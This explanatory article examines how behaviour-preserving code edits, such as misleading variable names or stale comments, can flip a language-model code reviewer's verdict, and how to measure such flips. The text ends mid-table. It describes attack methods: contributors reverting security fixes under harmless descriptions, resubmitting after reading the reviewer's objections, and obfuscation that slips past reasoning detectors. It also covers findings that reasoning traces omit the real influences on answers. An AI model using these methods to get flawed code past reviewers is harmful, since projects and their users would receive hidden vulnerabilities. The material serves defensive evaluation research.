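# Unstable reasoning in language models that review code: how small input changes alter the verdict

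## What a language-model code reviewer does and how its input can be altered

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before the change takes effect, partly to catch security flaws. The reviewer may notice that a function pastes user input straight into a database command, or that a loop runs one step past the end of an array. Software teams now give some of this reading to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language-model reviewer, working alone or inside a larger tool, reads code and judges whether it contains a security flaw. Its verdict is the final label, "vulnerable" or "safe".

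The verdict should depend on what the program does. But the model receives the program as text, which includes details that don't affect what the program does, such as names and comments. Two versions of a program that run identically can therefore get opposite verdicts. A flip is a difference in verdict between the original and the altered version. Many reviewers now write step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and it isn't obvious whether that makes flips rarer or more common.

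### What goes in and what comes out

In research, the input is usually just one function or file, pasted into a prompt with a question. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, gave four models whole source files from real projects, with a median length of 707 lines. They asked for answers in a fixed format: yes or no, a line number, the offending fragment, and an explanation.

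In daily use, the input is a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), a proposed change submitted for others to accept or reject. Its main part is the diff, which lists the lines removed and added. According to GitLab's documentation page *Code Review Flow*, the model behind GitLab's reviewer gets the diffs, the original versions of the files, the filenames, the author's title and description, and any review instructions the project has set. It also gets related material, such as tests, that an earlier pass over the repository (the project's store of code) has fetched. For a file longer than 10,000 lines, the model gets only the diff. OpenAI's guide for teams that want to run their own reviewer, *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, puts less into the prompt: the diff with five lines of context around each change, and a list of the changed files.

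Reviewers also differ in what they output. The OpenAI recipe has the model return a list of findings, each with an explanation, a line range, a priority and a confidence score, followed by an overall verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". Other products post comments on the relevant lines and never print the word "safe". When the service described in Anthropic's *Code Review* finds no issues, it reports this in a status entry on the pull request. In these products, a flip from "vulnerable" to "safe" therefore appears only as a missing comment.

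Here is an invented function in the language C, with a real kind of flaw:

```c
static int prices[8];

int get_price(int slot)
{
    if (slot > 8)
        return -1;
    return prices[slot];
}
```

The array holds eight numbers, at positions 0 to 7. The check turns away 9 and above but lets 8 through, along with every negative number, so a caller who controls `slot` can read memory that lies outside the array. Two reviewers might answer as follows (these outputs are invented too):

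| Direct classifier | Reasoning reviewer |
|---|---|
| VULNERABLE | `prices` has 8 elements, so valid positions run from 0 to 7. The check rejects only values above 8. A slot of 8 passes and reads past the end of the array. Negative values pass as well. Verdict: VULNERABLE |

A direct classifier gives its verdict with no text before it, while a reasoning reviewer first writes a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. In the format that Mitropoulos and colleagues used, the model answers yes or no before it writes an explanation. The explanation is therefore a justification rather than a reasoning trace, because it comes too late to shape the answer.

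The term "direct classifier" covers two kinds of model. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026), a review of 102 studies, separates large models that generate open-ended text from smaller "encoder-only" models such as CodeBERT, which researchers typically fine-tune (train further on examples) for one narrow task like classification. A fine-tuned encoder takes in a function and outputs a score, and it cannot write a reasoning trace. A large language model told to reply with one word is also a direct classifier, but one extra line in the prompt turns it into a reasoning reviewer. When an experiment compares reasoning with direct answers, it matters which kind of direct classifier it used, because an encoder also differs from a large model in size and training.

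### Where such reviewers are in use

As of 2026, the large vendors all sell a language-model code reviewer. GitHub, the biggest host of shared code, includes Copilot code review in every paid Copilot plan and offers two levels of effort. "Lite" gives quick feedback on common problems and costs an estimated $0.05 to $1 per review. "Balanced", the default, sends the pull request to what GitHub calls "a higher-reasoning model" and costs an estimated $0.25 to $5. Customers can't choose the model. In August, GitHub (2026) extended full reviews to pull requests opened by its own coding agent and removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. Copilot therefore reviews some code that no person wrote, in amounts that few people would read closely.

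Anthropic's service, a research preview, runs several agents on a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and then checks the possible problems they find against how the code behaves. Anthropic says a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic runs the tool on nearly all its own pull requests, and that the share receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Some of those comments may not identify real flaws. Google's Gemini Code Assist and OpenAI's Codex review pull requests on GitHub. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that Codex flags only problems in the priority classes P0 and P1.

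Some related products scan whole repositories for security flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool, in research preview, that tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it, which is a stronger check than rereading the code. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes a similar scanner, in public beta, that runs on the company's Mythos 5 model.

How much harm a changed verdict does depends on what the verdict decides. Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks a change. Copilot's reviews don't count as approvals by default either, but a GitHub preview feature lets an organization accept Copilot's approval where its rules would otherwise require a colleague's. Projects can also set up something similar themselves. Mitropoulos and colleagues reprint a workflow from the open-source project xbmc whose prompt tells Claude Code to approve the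 pull request if everything looks good. GitHub advises customers to add a human review to Copilot's. Without one, the model's verdict may be the last check before the code is merged.

### How the model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so each token the model writes can affect the ones that follow. In a direct classifier, the verdict depends on roughly one step, the one that produces "vulnerable" or "safe". A reasoning reviewer may take thousands of steps before it gives a verdict, and a small difference in the input can change what it writes at any of them.

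The drawing of tokens is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into it. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "vulnerable" scores one point higher than "safe" and every other token has a negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the model answers "vulnerable" 73% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ that rises to 88%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 62%. As $T$ approaches zero, the model's chance of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

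The same reviewer can give two different verdicts on the same input. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully eliminate this run-to-run variation, because servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change a close decision. Anthropic says of its scanner, "Scans are stochastic by design". An experimenter who runs the original code once and the altered code once can't tell whether a changed verdict came from the edit or from random variation.

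Models can be prompted or trained to write reasoning traces. A user can ask an ordinary model to work through a problem before answering, and the model produces something like the worked explanations in its training text. Developers can also use a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers they can check, and they adjust it so that traces ending in a right answer become more likely. Models trained this way write long traces unprompted and often go back over earlier steps. Vendors commonly hide the raw trace or show only a summary, which makes it harder to study.

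The effect of prompted reasoning is easier to isolate than that of trained reasoning, because a researcher can switch prompted reasoning on and off in one model while holding everything else fixed. Trained reasoning often comes in a different model, so a gap between the two reviewers might have some other cause. Some newer models reduce this problem by letting the user turn the reasoning down or off.

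### Counting the mistakes

To test a reviewer, researchers need to know beforehand whether the code has a flaw. Mitropoulos and colleagues used 247 files with a known flaw and 250 in which developers had repaired one, drawn as before-and-after pairs. The median repair changed five lines. To tell the two files in a pair apart, a reviewer has to respond to those few lines among several hundred identical ones.

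A flawed program that the reviewer labels "vulnerable" is a true positive (TP), and one that it labels "safe" is a missed flaw, or false negative (FN). A sound program that it labels "vulnerable" is a false alarm, or false positive (FP). Three standard measures follow:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

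Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of flawed programs that the reviewer flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are actually flawed. F1 combines recall and precision into one number that is high only if both are high.

Suppose a reviewer flags 80 of 100 flawed functions and 30 of 100 sound ones. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 73% (80 of 110 alarms), and its F1 is 0.76. At the same rates, in a codebase where 10 of 1,000 functions are flawed, it would catch 8 of the 10 but also flag 297 of the 990 sound functions, so its precision would drop below 3%. Precision and F1 from a balanced test set are therefore poor guides to performance on a real repository, where flaws are rare. F1 can also mislead because a reviewer that labelled every function in the balanced set "vulnerable", without examining any code, would score 0.67.

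A model can also give the correct label based on a wrong finding. Mitropoulos and colleagues manually compared every detection on flawed files with the actual repair, and separated out the cases where the model had flagged an unrelated issue or offered only generalities. Studies that score only the label count those cases as successes.

Papers in this field often use two kinds of catalogue number. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw in a specific piece of software. For example, CVE-2024-3094 is a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of flaw. CWE-89 is SQL injection, where user input becomes part of a database command, and the fault in `get_price` is CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read. Researchers often build test sets from CVE records and break down the results by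 CWE.

### Edits that leave the program's behaviour alone

A behaviour-preserving change edits the source text without changing what the program does or removing its flaw. Such edits can reach a reviewer in two ways.

One channel is the code that the compiler translates into a form a machine can run. In `get_price`, a programmer could replace the test `slot > 8` with `!(slot <= 8)`. The two conditions are true for the same numbers, so the function behaves as before and its check is still faulty. A reviewer that follows the logic has a little more work to do but should reach the same verdict.

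The other channel is the names and comments, which affect only readers. The compiler needs names to match but doesn't use their meaning, and it discards comments. Someone could rename `slot` to `x`, or `get_price` to `get_checked_price`, or add a comment claiming that the caller has already validated the number, and the program would run the same even if the claim were false. Human readers and language models both routinely take hints from such text, and the hints are usually helpful. Anthropic suggests that customers who want fewer false alarms give its reviewer a rule that claims about behaviour need a citation to the source, "not an inference from naming". If a name can lead a reviewer to raise a false alarm, it can presumably also lead one to dismiss a real problem.

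A changed verdict means something different in each channel, so it is useful to consider them separately. If the code's logic has been restructured, a wrong verdict may show only that the reviewer failed to follow harder code. If only a comment has changed, the reviewer has been influenced by text that has no effect on the program.

It is not always obvious whether an edit preserves a program's behaviour. A Python program can look up a function by name while it runs, so renaming the function without updating the lookup can break the program. Some comments in Go are instructions to the build system, so editing them can change what is built. The definition of "behaviour" must also suit the flaw being studied. Some cryptographic code leaks secrets through how long it takes to run, so an edit that changes the timing but not the outputs may repair or create a flaw. An experimenter who claims that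 an edit preserves behaviour has to show it, by argument or by running tests.

### Who might alter the input

The simplest case is a malicious contributor to an open-source project, where strangers may propose changes. The contributor writes the code in the pull request, including its names and comments, as well as the title, description and commit messages (the notes attached to each saved step). Mitropoulos and colleagues consider an attacker who finds an old security fix in the project's public history and proposes undoing it under a harmless description, so the attacker doesn't need to invent a flaw. They cite XZ Utils as a precedent for hostile code under a benign label. A trusted maintainer of that project hid a backdoor in what looked like routine maintenance, and it went unnoticed for months.

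Sometimes a contributor also controls part of the reviewer's instructions. GitHub reads a project's custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. GitLab uses only the project's default branch when it reads the rules that exempt merge requests from automatic review, so an unmerged change can't alter those rules.

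The other route is a compromised dependency. Most programs use packages that other people maintain, and an attacker who takes over a package controls all of its source text, but not the rest of the project that uses it. The reviewer may never see the hostile code, because an update can appear in the pull request as only a new version number. According to GitHub, Copilot skips dependency files such as `package.json`.

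Neither attacker can change the model, the vendor's instructions to it, or the temperature. The altered code must also compile, pass the project's tests, look ordinary to anyone who glances at it, and still contain the flaw. The contributor often gets feedback, though, because reviewers post their findings on the pull request and some run again after every revision. The contributor can then read the objection, edit, and resubmit. An adaptive test imitates this by revising the altered input after each of the reviewer's answers, and it generally finds more flips than a test with a fixed list of edits. *CoTDeceptor* (2025) reported that deliberately obscured code can get past both static analysis tools, which check code without running it, and language-model detectors that reason before answering. This result alone does not show whether a direct classifier would have done better.

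Ordinary programming can flip the verdict without an attacker. Programmers rename variables and restructure conditions every day, and they leave comments in place long after the code beneath them has changed.

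## How a small change in the code can reach the verdict

A misleading name can change a reasoning reviewer's verdict by changing a single early step of the trace. The function below and both traces are invented.

```c
static char packet[64];

void store(const char *src, int n)
{
    if (n > 64)
        return;
    memcpy(packet, src, n);
}
```

`memcpy` copies `n` bytes from `src` into `packet`, which has room for 64. The check rejects any larger `n`, but `n` is a signed integer, so a negative value passes. `memcpy` takes its length as an unsigned number, so C converts −1 into the largest value that type can hold, about 18 quintillion on a 64-bit machine. The copy then runs far past the end of `packet`.

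Suppose a programmer renames `n` to `checked_len` throughout and touches nothing else.

| Step | Trace for `n` | Trace for `checked_len` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `packet` holds 64 bytes. | `packet` holds 64 bytes. |
| 2 | The function returns if `n` exceeds 64, so `n` is at most 64 at the copy. | The function returns if `checked_len` exceeds 64, so it is at most 64 at the copy. |
| **3 (the traces part here)** | `n` is a signed `int`, and nothing rejects values below zero. | `checked_len` is a validated length, so it lies between 0 and 64. |
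| 4 | `memcpy` treats −1 as an enormous unsigned length. | `memcpy` copies at most 64 bytes, which fit. |
| 5 | The copy can overrun `packet`. Verdict: VULNERABLE | The copy stays inside `packet`. Verdict: SAFE |

In the right-hand column, step 3 gives a lower limit that the code doesn't enforce. Steps 4 and 5 follow from it, so a reader who checks only whether each step follows from the one before could miss the mistake.

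A model might also overlook the negative value under the original name. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) lists mistakes about data types and arithmetic among eight kinds of reasoning failure in vulnerability detection. If a researcher sampled many traces for each version, both versions would probably produce some traces that catch the negative value and some that miss it. The claim is only that the rename makes a miss more likely.

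### False premises and misplaced attention

In the example, the name `checked_len` supplies a false premise, and a comment can do the same. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that frees a cache entry and then passes the entry's name to a logging call. Using memory after freeing it is a serious flaw. Earlier in the function, a stale comment describes a call to `cache_remove` as removing the entry, although the call only takes a key out of an index. The model assumed from the comment that this call had freed the memory, so it placed the flaw several lines too early. Its verdict was still correct because the false premise happened to suggest that the code was vulnerable, whereas `checked_len` suggests that the code is safe.

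Models also rely on premises that aren't in the input. Hu and colleagues had two security experts read the free-form explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Between 19% and 34% of each model's responses relied on claims about other functions or project conventions that the supplied code couldn't confirm. In one response, Claude Sonnet 5 called a function safe because of "an accepted kernel convention". Seeing a function's name without its body encourages this kind of guess.

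Names affect how well models detect vulnerabilities. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the tested models did worse after a tool obscured the names, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports worse performance after renaming, reordering and even reformatting. But obscuring names mostly removes helpful hints, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of misleading names.

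A reviewer can also reason accurately about the wrong lines. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a function where a call to `strncpy` reads outside a buffer. The model called the function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf`, and it described the faulty `strncpy` as good practice. `sprintf` is a well-known source of overflows, and programmers often recommend `strncpy` as a safer way to copy text, which may explain the mix-up. If the suspicious line is harmless, a reviewer may clear it and answer "safe" without having looked at the real flaw.

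### Conclusions that arrive early

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when a model settles on its answer. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded its confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for maths problems, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In the median trace, the largest jump was 4.6 times the size of the second largest. On average, that sentence came nearer the middle of the trace than the end. Gemma-4-26B often settled after 13% to 23% of its tokens.

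The researchers then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The later sentences often announced a recheck or expressed doubt, but they had little influence on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also found, by truncating traces, that the steps after the answer becomes fixed are largely redundant.

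If models reviewing code behave like those Scalena and colleagues studied, a misleading name influences the verdict before the decisive sentence, and a closing promise to double-check offers less protection than a reader might expect. This is an extrapolation, because the study used maths, logic and science questions and kept only traces in which the reasoning had made the model much more confident. Scalena and colleagues also found that models often held one answer with some confidence before the decisive sentence and then revised it. *TitanCA* (2026), a report on using language-model agents to find vulnerabilities, therefore probably goes too far when it states that a single model has no internal mechanism to challenge its own reasoning.

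There is some evidence that models also reach early conclusions when reviewing code. Hu and colleagues had six models fill in structured records of their reasoning, and a mostly automatic audit compared those records with the source code. Of 1,468 functions that all six models reviewed, 103 were safe functions that every model called vulnerable. The audit found a reasoning error in 98% of those cases. In 32.3% of 777 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, it found exactly the same errors for both versions. The researchers conclude that the models recognised a dangerous-looking pattern and then invented steps to justify a premature verdict. However, the audit can't show when a model reached its verdict. These early verdicts also erred towards false alarms, so they don't show whether a reassuring name produces verdicts of "safe" that are equally hard to change.

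### Errors that compound

A longer trace has more places to go wrong. If each of $k$ steps is right with probability $p$, the chance that all of them are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^k$$

If a model traces code in 20 steps and gets each one right independently with probability $p = 0.99$, the chance of a trace with no errors is 82%. At $p = 0.97$, it is 54%. An edit can also lower this chance by making a single step harder. If a misleading name reduces the probability for one step to 0.5 and the other 19 stay at 0.99, the chance falls to 41%.

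The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The first assumption is doubtful. Lu and colleagues sorted the reasoning errors they found into twelve failure modes and observed that errors often occur together. For example, a model may misread a branch and then base a later false claim on that misreading. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more traces without errors than the formula predicts, and the other traces have several errors each.

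An error also doesn't always affect the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but reached the correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model had repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a sound argument for their answer. Because the sample includes only correct answers, it can't show how often errors lead to wrong ones, but it shows that $p^k$ doesn't estimate a reviewer's accuracy. With two possible labels, even a bad trace sometimes ends in the right one.

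If a language model repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, the chance that a step ends up right rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)r$. At $p = 0.97$ and $r = 0.5$, the chance that all 20 steps end up right rises from 54% to 74%. However, $r$ is hard to estimate.

Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning trace, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*). The table gives the share of these continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

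| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice exams | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma reached the right answer in most cases despite the planted error. The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained specially for reasoning, was much less affected by these errors on the two harder sets, though its sample was smaller and left out short traces. Errors planted early did more harm than late ones. For Gemma, 33.5% of early errors led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of late ones.

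The rate at which the models *noticed* the error is much less certain. An automatic judge classed 27% of Gemma's continuations as explicit self-corrections, with remarks such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". But changing the judge's instructions could move the share of correct continuations classed as silently ignoring the error from 4% to 89%. Human annotators read many of the self-corrections as silent, so 27% is too high.

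Other findings on self-correction are mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover within one answer after edits to their reasoning, such as a changed number or a swapped comparison operator. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a significant loss of accuracy when the answer in a correct first step was changed by 1 or 10.

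Recovery may be harder in the `checked_len` case than in any of these tests. The researchers left the question unchanged, so a model can find a planted error by rereading the question. In the `checked_len` case, the misleading name is in the code itself, so a reviewer that rereads the code sees it again.

### Close calls and contradictions

A direct classifier produces no reasoning trace, but an edit can still flip its verdict by shifting the scores of the two labels. Whether the same edit flips the verdict can vary between functions, depending on how far apart the scores were. Suppose an edit shifts the difference between the scores by half a point towards "safe". If "vulnerable" was ahead by 5 points, its probability at temperature 1 falls from 99.3% to 98.9%, which is barely noticeable. If it was ahead by 0.2 points, its probability falls from 55% to 43%, and "safe" becomes the more likely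 answer.

Surface features seem to have only a small effect on average. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* tested five fine-tuned models that answered without explicit reasoning, and compared their performance on pairs of flawed and repaired functions with how different the two versions looked. The correlation was statistically significant but below 0.1 for every model. An effect this weak would matter mainly when a model is nearly undecided between the two verdicts.

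In a reasoning reviewer, the close call usually comes earlier. By the time the model writes its verdict, the trace has often stated the conclusion outright, which makes the matching label very probable. The sudden jumps in confidence that Scalena and colleagues measured suggest that the sensitive point is a sentence somewhere in the trace. In the invented example, that is step 3, where "nothing rejects values below zero" and "a validated length" may have had nearly equal chances. (Some traces never settle at all, as in the runaway reasoning that a benchmark named CodeCrash has recorded.)

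A model's verdict may not match its trace, even when the trace is sound. In one record from Hu and colleagues, the trace showed a null pointer and, in the next step, the program reading through it, yet the model marked the function as free of null-pointer flaws. Their check for consistency between reasoning and verdict failed about 64% of the records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect ones. The check also fails any record whose claim lacks supporting steps in the record, so the share of outright contradictions must be lower.

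This kind of contradiction is possible because the model has both the trace and the original code in its input when it writes the verdict. Even if the trace correctly finds the negative length, the name `checked_len` could still make the model more likely to answer "safe".

### Whether the trace produces the verdict

Most of these routes pass through the trace, so they depend on the written steps affecting the answer. Researchers test this by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts early experiments on Claude models in which truncating a trace, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

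A possible reason is that the trace matters more on questions the model finds difficult, as it did when Jia and Mu planted errors in traces. Changing a number in Gemma's trace led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and in 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. On easy questions the model apparently didn't need its written steps. The automatic scoring exaggerates part of this pattern. When human annotators checked a random sample, they attributed a wrong answer to the planted error in 24% of the hard-puzzle cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three question sets stayed the same.

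Finding security flaws looks like a hard task by this standard. Hu and colleagues had experts read explanations from four models, and those models scored between 46% and 60% on the study's pairs of flawed and repaired code, where random guessing would score 50%. A reviewer's trace therefore probably has a substantial effect on its verdict in this task. But this is an inference from experiments on puzzles and arithmetic, because no one in these experiments planted errors in a code reviewer's trace.

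Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text at the start of the reasoning trace as if the model had written it. When they asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, an expected item (Einstein, in that case) appeared in over 99% of answers. After they inserted a resolution to leave that item out, it appeared in only 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the reason given for the omission. The effect is large, but the inserted text specified what to leave out, and a list of "greatest scientists" has no correct answer that would counteract it. A false statement about a buffer length would probably have a smaller effect.

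Some edits have a measurable effect inside the model but not enough to change its answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether to move a log file that might be locked. The researchers replaced the words about the lock in the model's own trace with their opposites. In Qwen3-8B, an internal measure of whether the file was locked fell from 8.8 to 2.5, and the command to move the file became more likely. But the model never moved a locked file after any of these edits. *Computation, Not Memory* points out that the edits left the rest of the trace in place, including any conclusion or plan the model had already written down.

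The most extreme case is *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which trained models on maths problems paired with reasoning traces from unrelated problems. The models solved 82% of problems similar to those in training without ever writing a valid trace. They must have computed the answers in some way that the text didn't record, or recorded only in a form no reader would recognise. Few models that review code will have been trained this way, but the experiment shows that correct answers don't require valid written reasoning.

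### Reasons that the trace leaves out

A trace can influence the answer and still omit other influences on it. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Hao and colleagues asked their models why the expected item was missing. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they mostly gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. By analogy, the name `checked_len` could sway a reviewer whose trace never mentions it.

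In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for altered questions that leave the answer right but make the reasoning wrong, the opposite of a flip. Their method inserts random tokens into a question, then uses the model's gradients (calculations of how each token affects the output) to replace some of them, aiming to disrupt the reasoning while keeping the answer right. One language model checks that the question still means the same, and another judges the reasoning. Averaged over two sets of maths questions and one of commonsense questions, the method succeeded on 3.7% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and up to 13.7% for Llama-3-8B.

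Those numbers need to be read with care, partly because the models had to give the answer before the reasoning, which built in some separation between the two. Random insertions alone also produced much of the effect. On grade-school maths with Llama-3-8B, they succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. In 30% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, the altered question led to a wrong answer. The experiment does show that a model's answer can stay the same while its explanation changes. This applies most directly to code reviewers that print a yes or no first and justify it afterwards.

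Code review shows a similar separation between written reasoning and verdict, even when nothing has been deliberately altered. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, each kind of reasoning error was about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, with differences of at most five percentage points. Some of these errors are bookkeeping slips, such as referring to an execution path the model never declared, and there is little reason to expect them to affect the verdict. Still, if written reasoning largely determined the verdicts, we would expect the wrong ones to have worse reasoning behind them.

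### If the trace is partly a rationalisation

The evidence suggests that early steps on hard questions often shape the answer, while later steps, and many steps on easy questions, describe a decision the model has already reached by other means. It is therefore risky to diagnose a flipped verdict by finding where the two traces diverge. In the invented example, step 3 might have caused the wrong verdict, or it might be the first visible sign that the name had already changed the decision.

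An experiment could test whether the verdict depends on step 3 of the trace or on the name itself. A researcher would give the model the renamed code with the sound version of step 3 already written, and the original code with the false version, and let it finish each trace many times. If the verdicts changed with the step, the trace would be determining them. Correcting the trace would help little if the verdicts changed with the name instead, and the remedy would have to start with the input.

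Rationalisation also weakens the argument that a reasoning reviewer is safer because people can inspect its reasons. A trace that never mentions a misleading comment is poor evidence that the comment had no effect. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation can also do harm. A developer who trusted Claude's report about `sprintf` would fix the wrong line. According to *TitanCA*, developers who recognise that an explanation is wrong tend to dismiss the whole warning, including the part that was right.

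## How changes in reasoning and verdict are measured

A researcher who wants to know whether a rename changes a reviewer's verdicts has to decide what to count, and different counts can support opposite headlines. Suppose the researcher runs a reviewer once on each of 100 flawed functions, renames some variables, and runs it once more on each. These results are invented:

| | Altered version: "vulnerable" | Altered version: "safe" |
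|---|---|---|
| **Original: "vulnerable"** | 70 | 15 |
| **Original: "safe"** | 5 | 10 |

### Flip rate and net shift

Let $n$ be the number of functions, $b$ the number whose verdict goes from "vulnerable" to "safe", and $c$ the number that go the other way. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{c-b}{n}$$

In the table, 20 verdicts flip, a rate of 20%. The detection rate falls from 85% to 75%, a net shift of −10 percentage points.

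Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift. If 15 of 100 verdicts had changed in each direction, the detection rate would have stayed the same even though 30% of the verdicts flipped and the reviewer missed 15 flaws it had caught before. The flip rate counts these changes but not their direction, so an experiment with false comments, for example, has to report newly missed and newly caught flaws separately. Neither number measures whether a "vulnerable" verdict is based on the real flaw, so some experimenters also score the root cause that the reviewer names.

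In practice, verdict changes often cancel each other out and leave the overall score nearly unchanged. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested tools that look for malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent. It ran each detector three times on the same input. The standard deviation of F1 across runs was no more than 0.02 in 23 of 28 settings, yet on one collection of skills, two of the detectors changed their verdict on 57.4% and 64.3% of the items.

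### Flips without an edit

Suppose a reviewer flags a certain flaw with probability 0.9 each time it reads the code. Two independent runs on identical code disagree if one flags the flaw and the other misses it, which can happen in either order:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

Now suppose an edit lowers the probability to 0.8. The original and the altered version get different verdicts with probability

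$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

A flip rate means little without a repeated-run baseline, the rate at which verdicts change when the input doesn't. Here, 26% of verdicts flipped after the edit and detection fell by 10 points, but 18% of verdicts would have flipped without the edit. A paper that reported only the 26% would wrongly suggest that the edit had changed a quarter of the verdicts.

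Ideally the baseline covers both versions. Two runs on the altered code disagree 32% of the time, since $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The average of 18% and 32% is 25%, only one point short of the 26% between versions. This is no accident. For any probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The left side is the expected flip rate. The fraction on the right is how often repeated runs on the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions. The edit adds only the square of the change in probability, so a 10-percentage-point fall in detection raises the flip rate by one percentage point. Flip rates are therefore poor at detecting modest shifts, even with a good baseline.

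Comparing disagreement rates can mislead when the baseline is poor. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code containing a flaw he had already found by hand. The model found the flaw in 8 runs. When he supplied about 12,000 lines, including the same flaw, it succeeded in 1 run out of 100. If those frequencies are the true probabilities, two runs on the shorter input disagree about the flaw 15% of the time, while a run on the shorter input and a run on the longer one disagree 9% of the time. Someone who had only the 15% figure as a baseline might conclude that the extra code made o3 more consistent. In a sense it did, because o3 missed the flaw in 99 of the 100 runs on the longer input.

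A flip rate needs to be compared with how often labels change when the input stays the same, as in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026). A model labelled 200 agent skills at temperature zero. Eleven labels changed on an identical rerun, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, so much of the apparent effect of rewording was probably ordinary variation. Seven skills changed both times, whereas only about one would be expected to if the changes were independent, so the instability seems to be concentrated in a small set of borderline cases.

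How the probabilities are spread across functions also matters. A 10-point fall in the detection rate could mean that the chance of detection drops from 0.9 to 0.8 on every function, or that one function in ten goes from certain detection to a certain miss while the others don't change. The second case is worse for a project that relies on the reviewer, because an attack on the affected functions would succeed every time. Distinguishing the two cases requires several runs of each version.

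### How much reviewers vary from run to run

Researchers summarise repeated runs in several ways. If $k$ of $r$ runs on one input end in "vulnerable", the pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs with matching verdicts:

$$A = \frac{\binom{k}{2} + \binom{r-k}{2}}{\binom{r}{2}}$$

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) uses modal agreement, the share of runs that return the most common verdict. If two of three runs return "vulnerable", modal agreement is 67%, but pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of runs with the same verdict, is only 33%. With two possible verdicts, modal agreement can't fall below 50%, so a figure that looks moderate, such as 60%, is close to the minimum.

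Many papers report the share of inputs on which every run agreed. This number depends heavily on how many runs there were. For the reviewer that flags a flaw with probability 0.9, it behaves like this:

| Runs | Chance that all runs agree |
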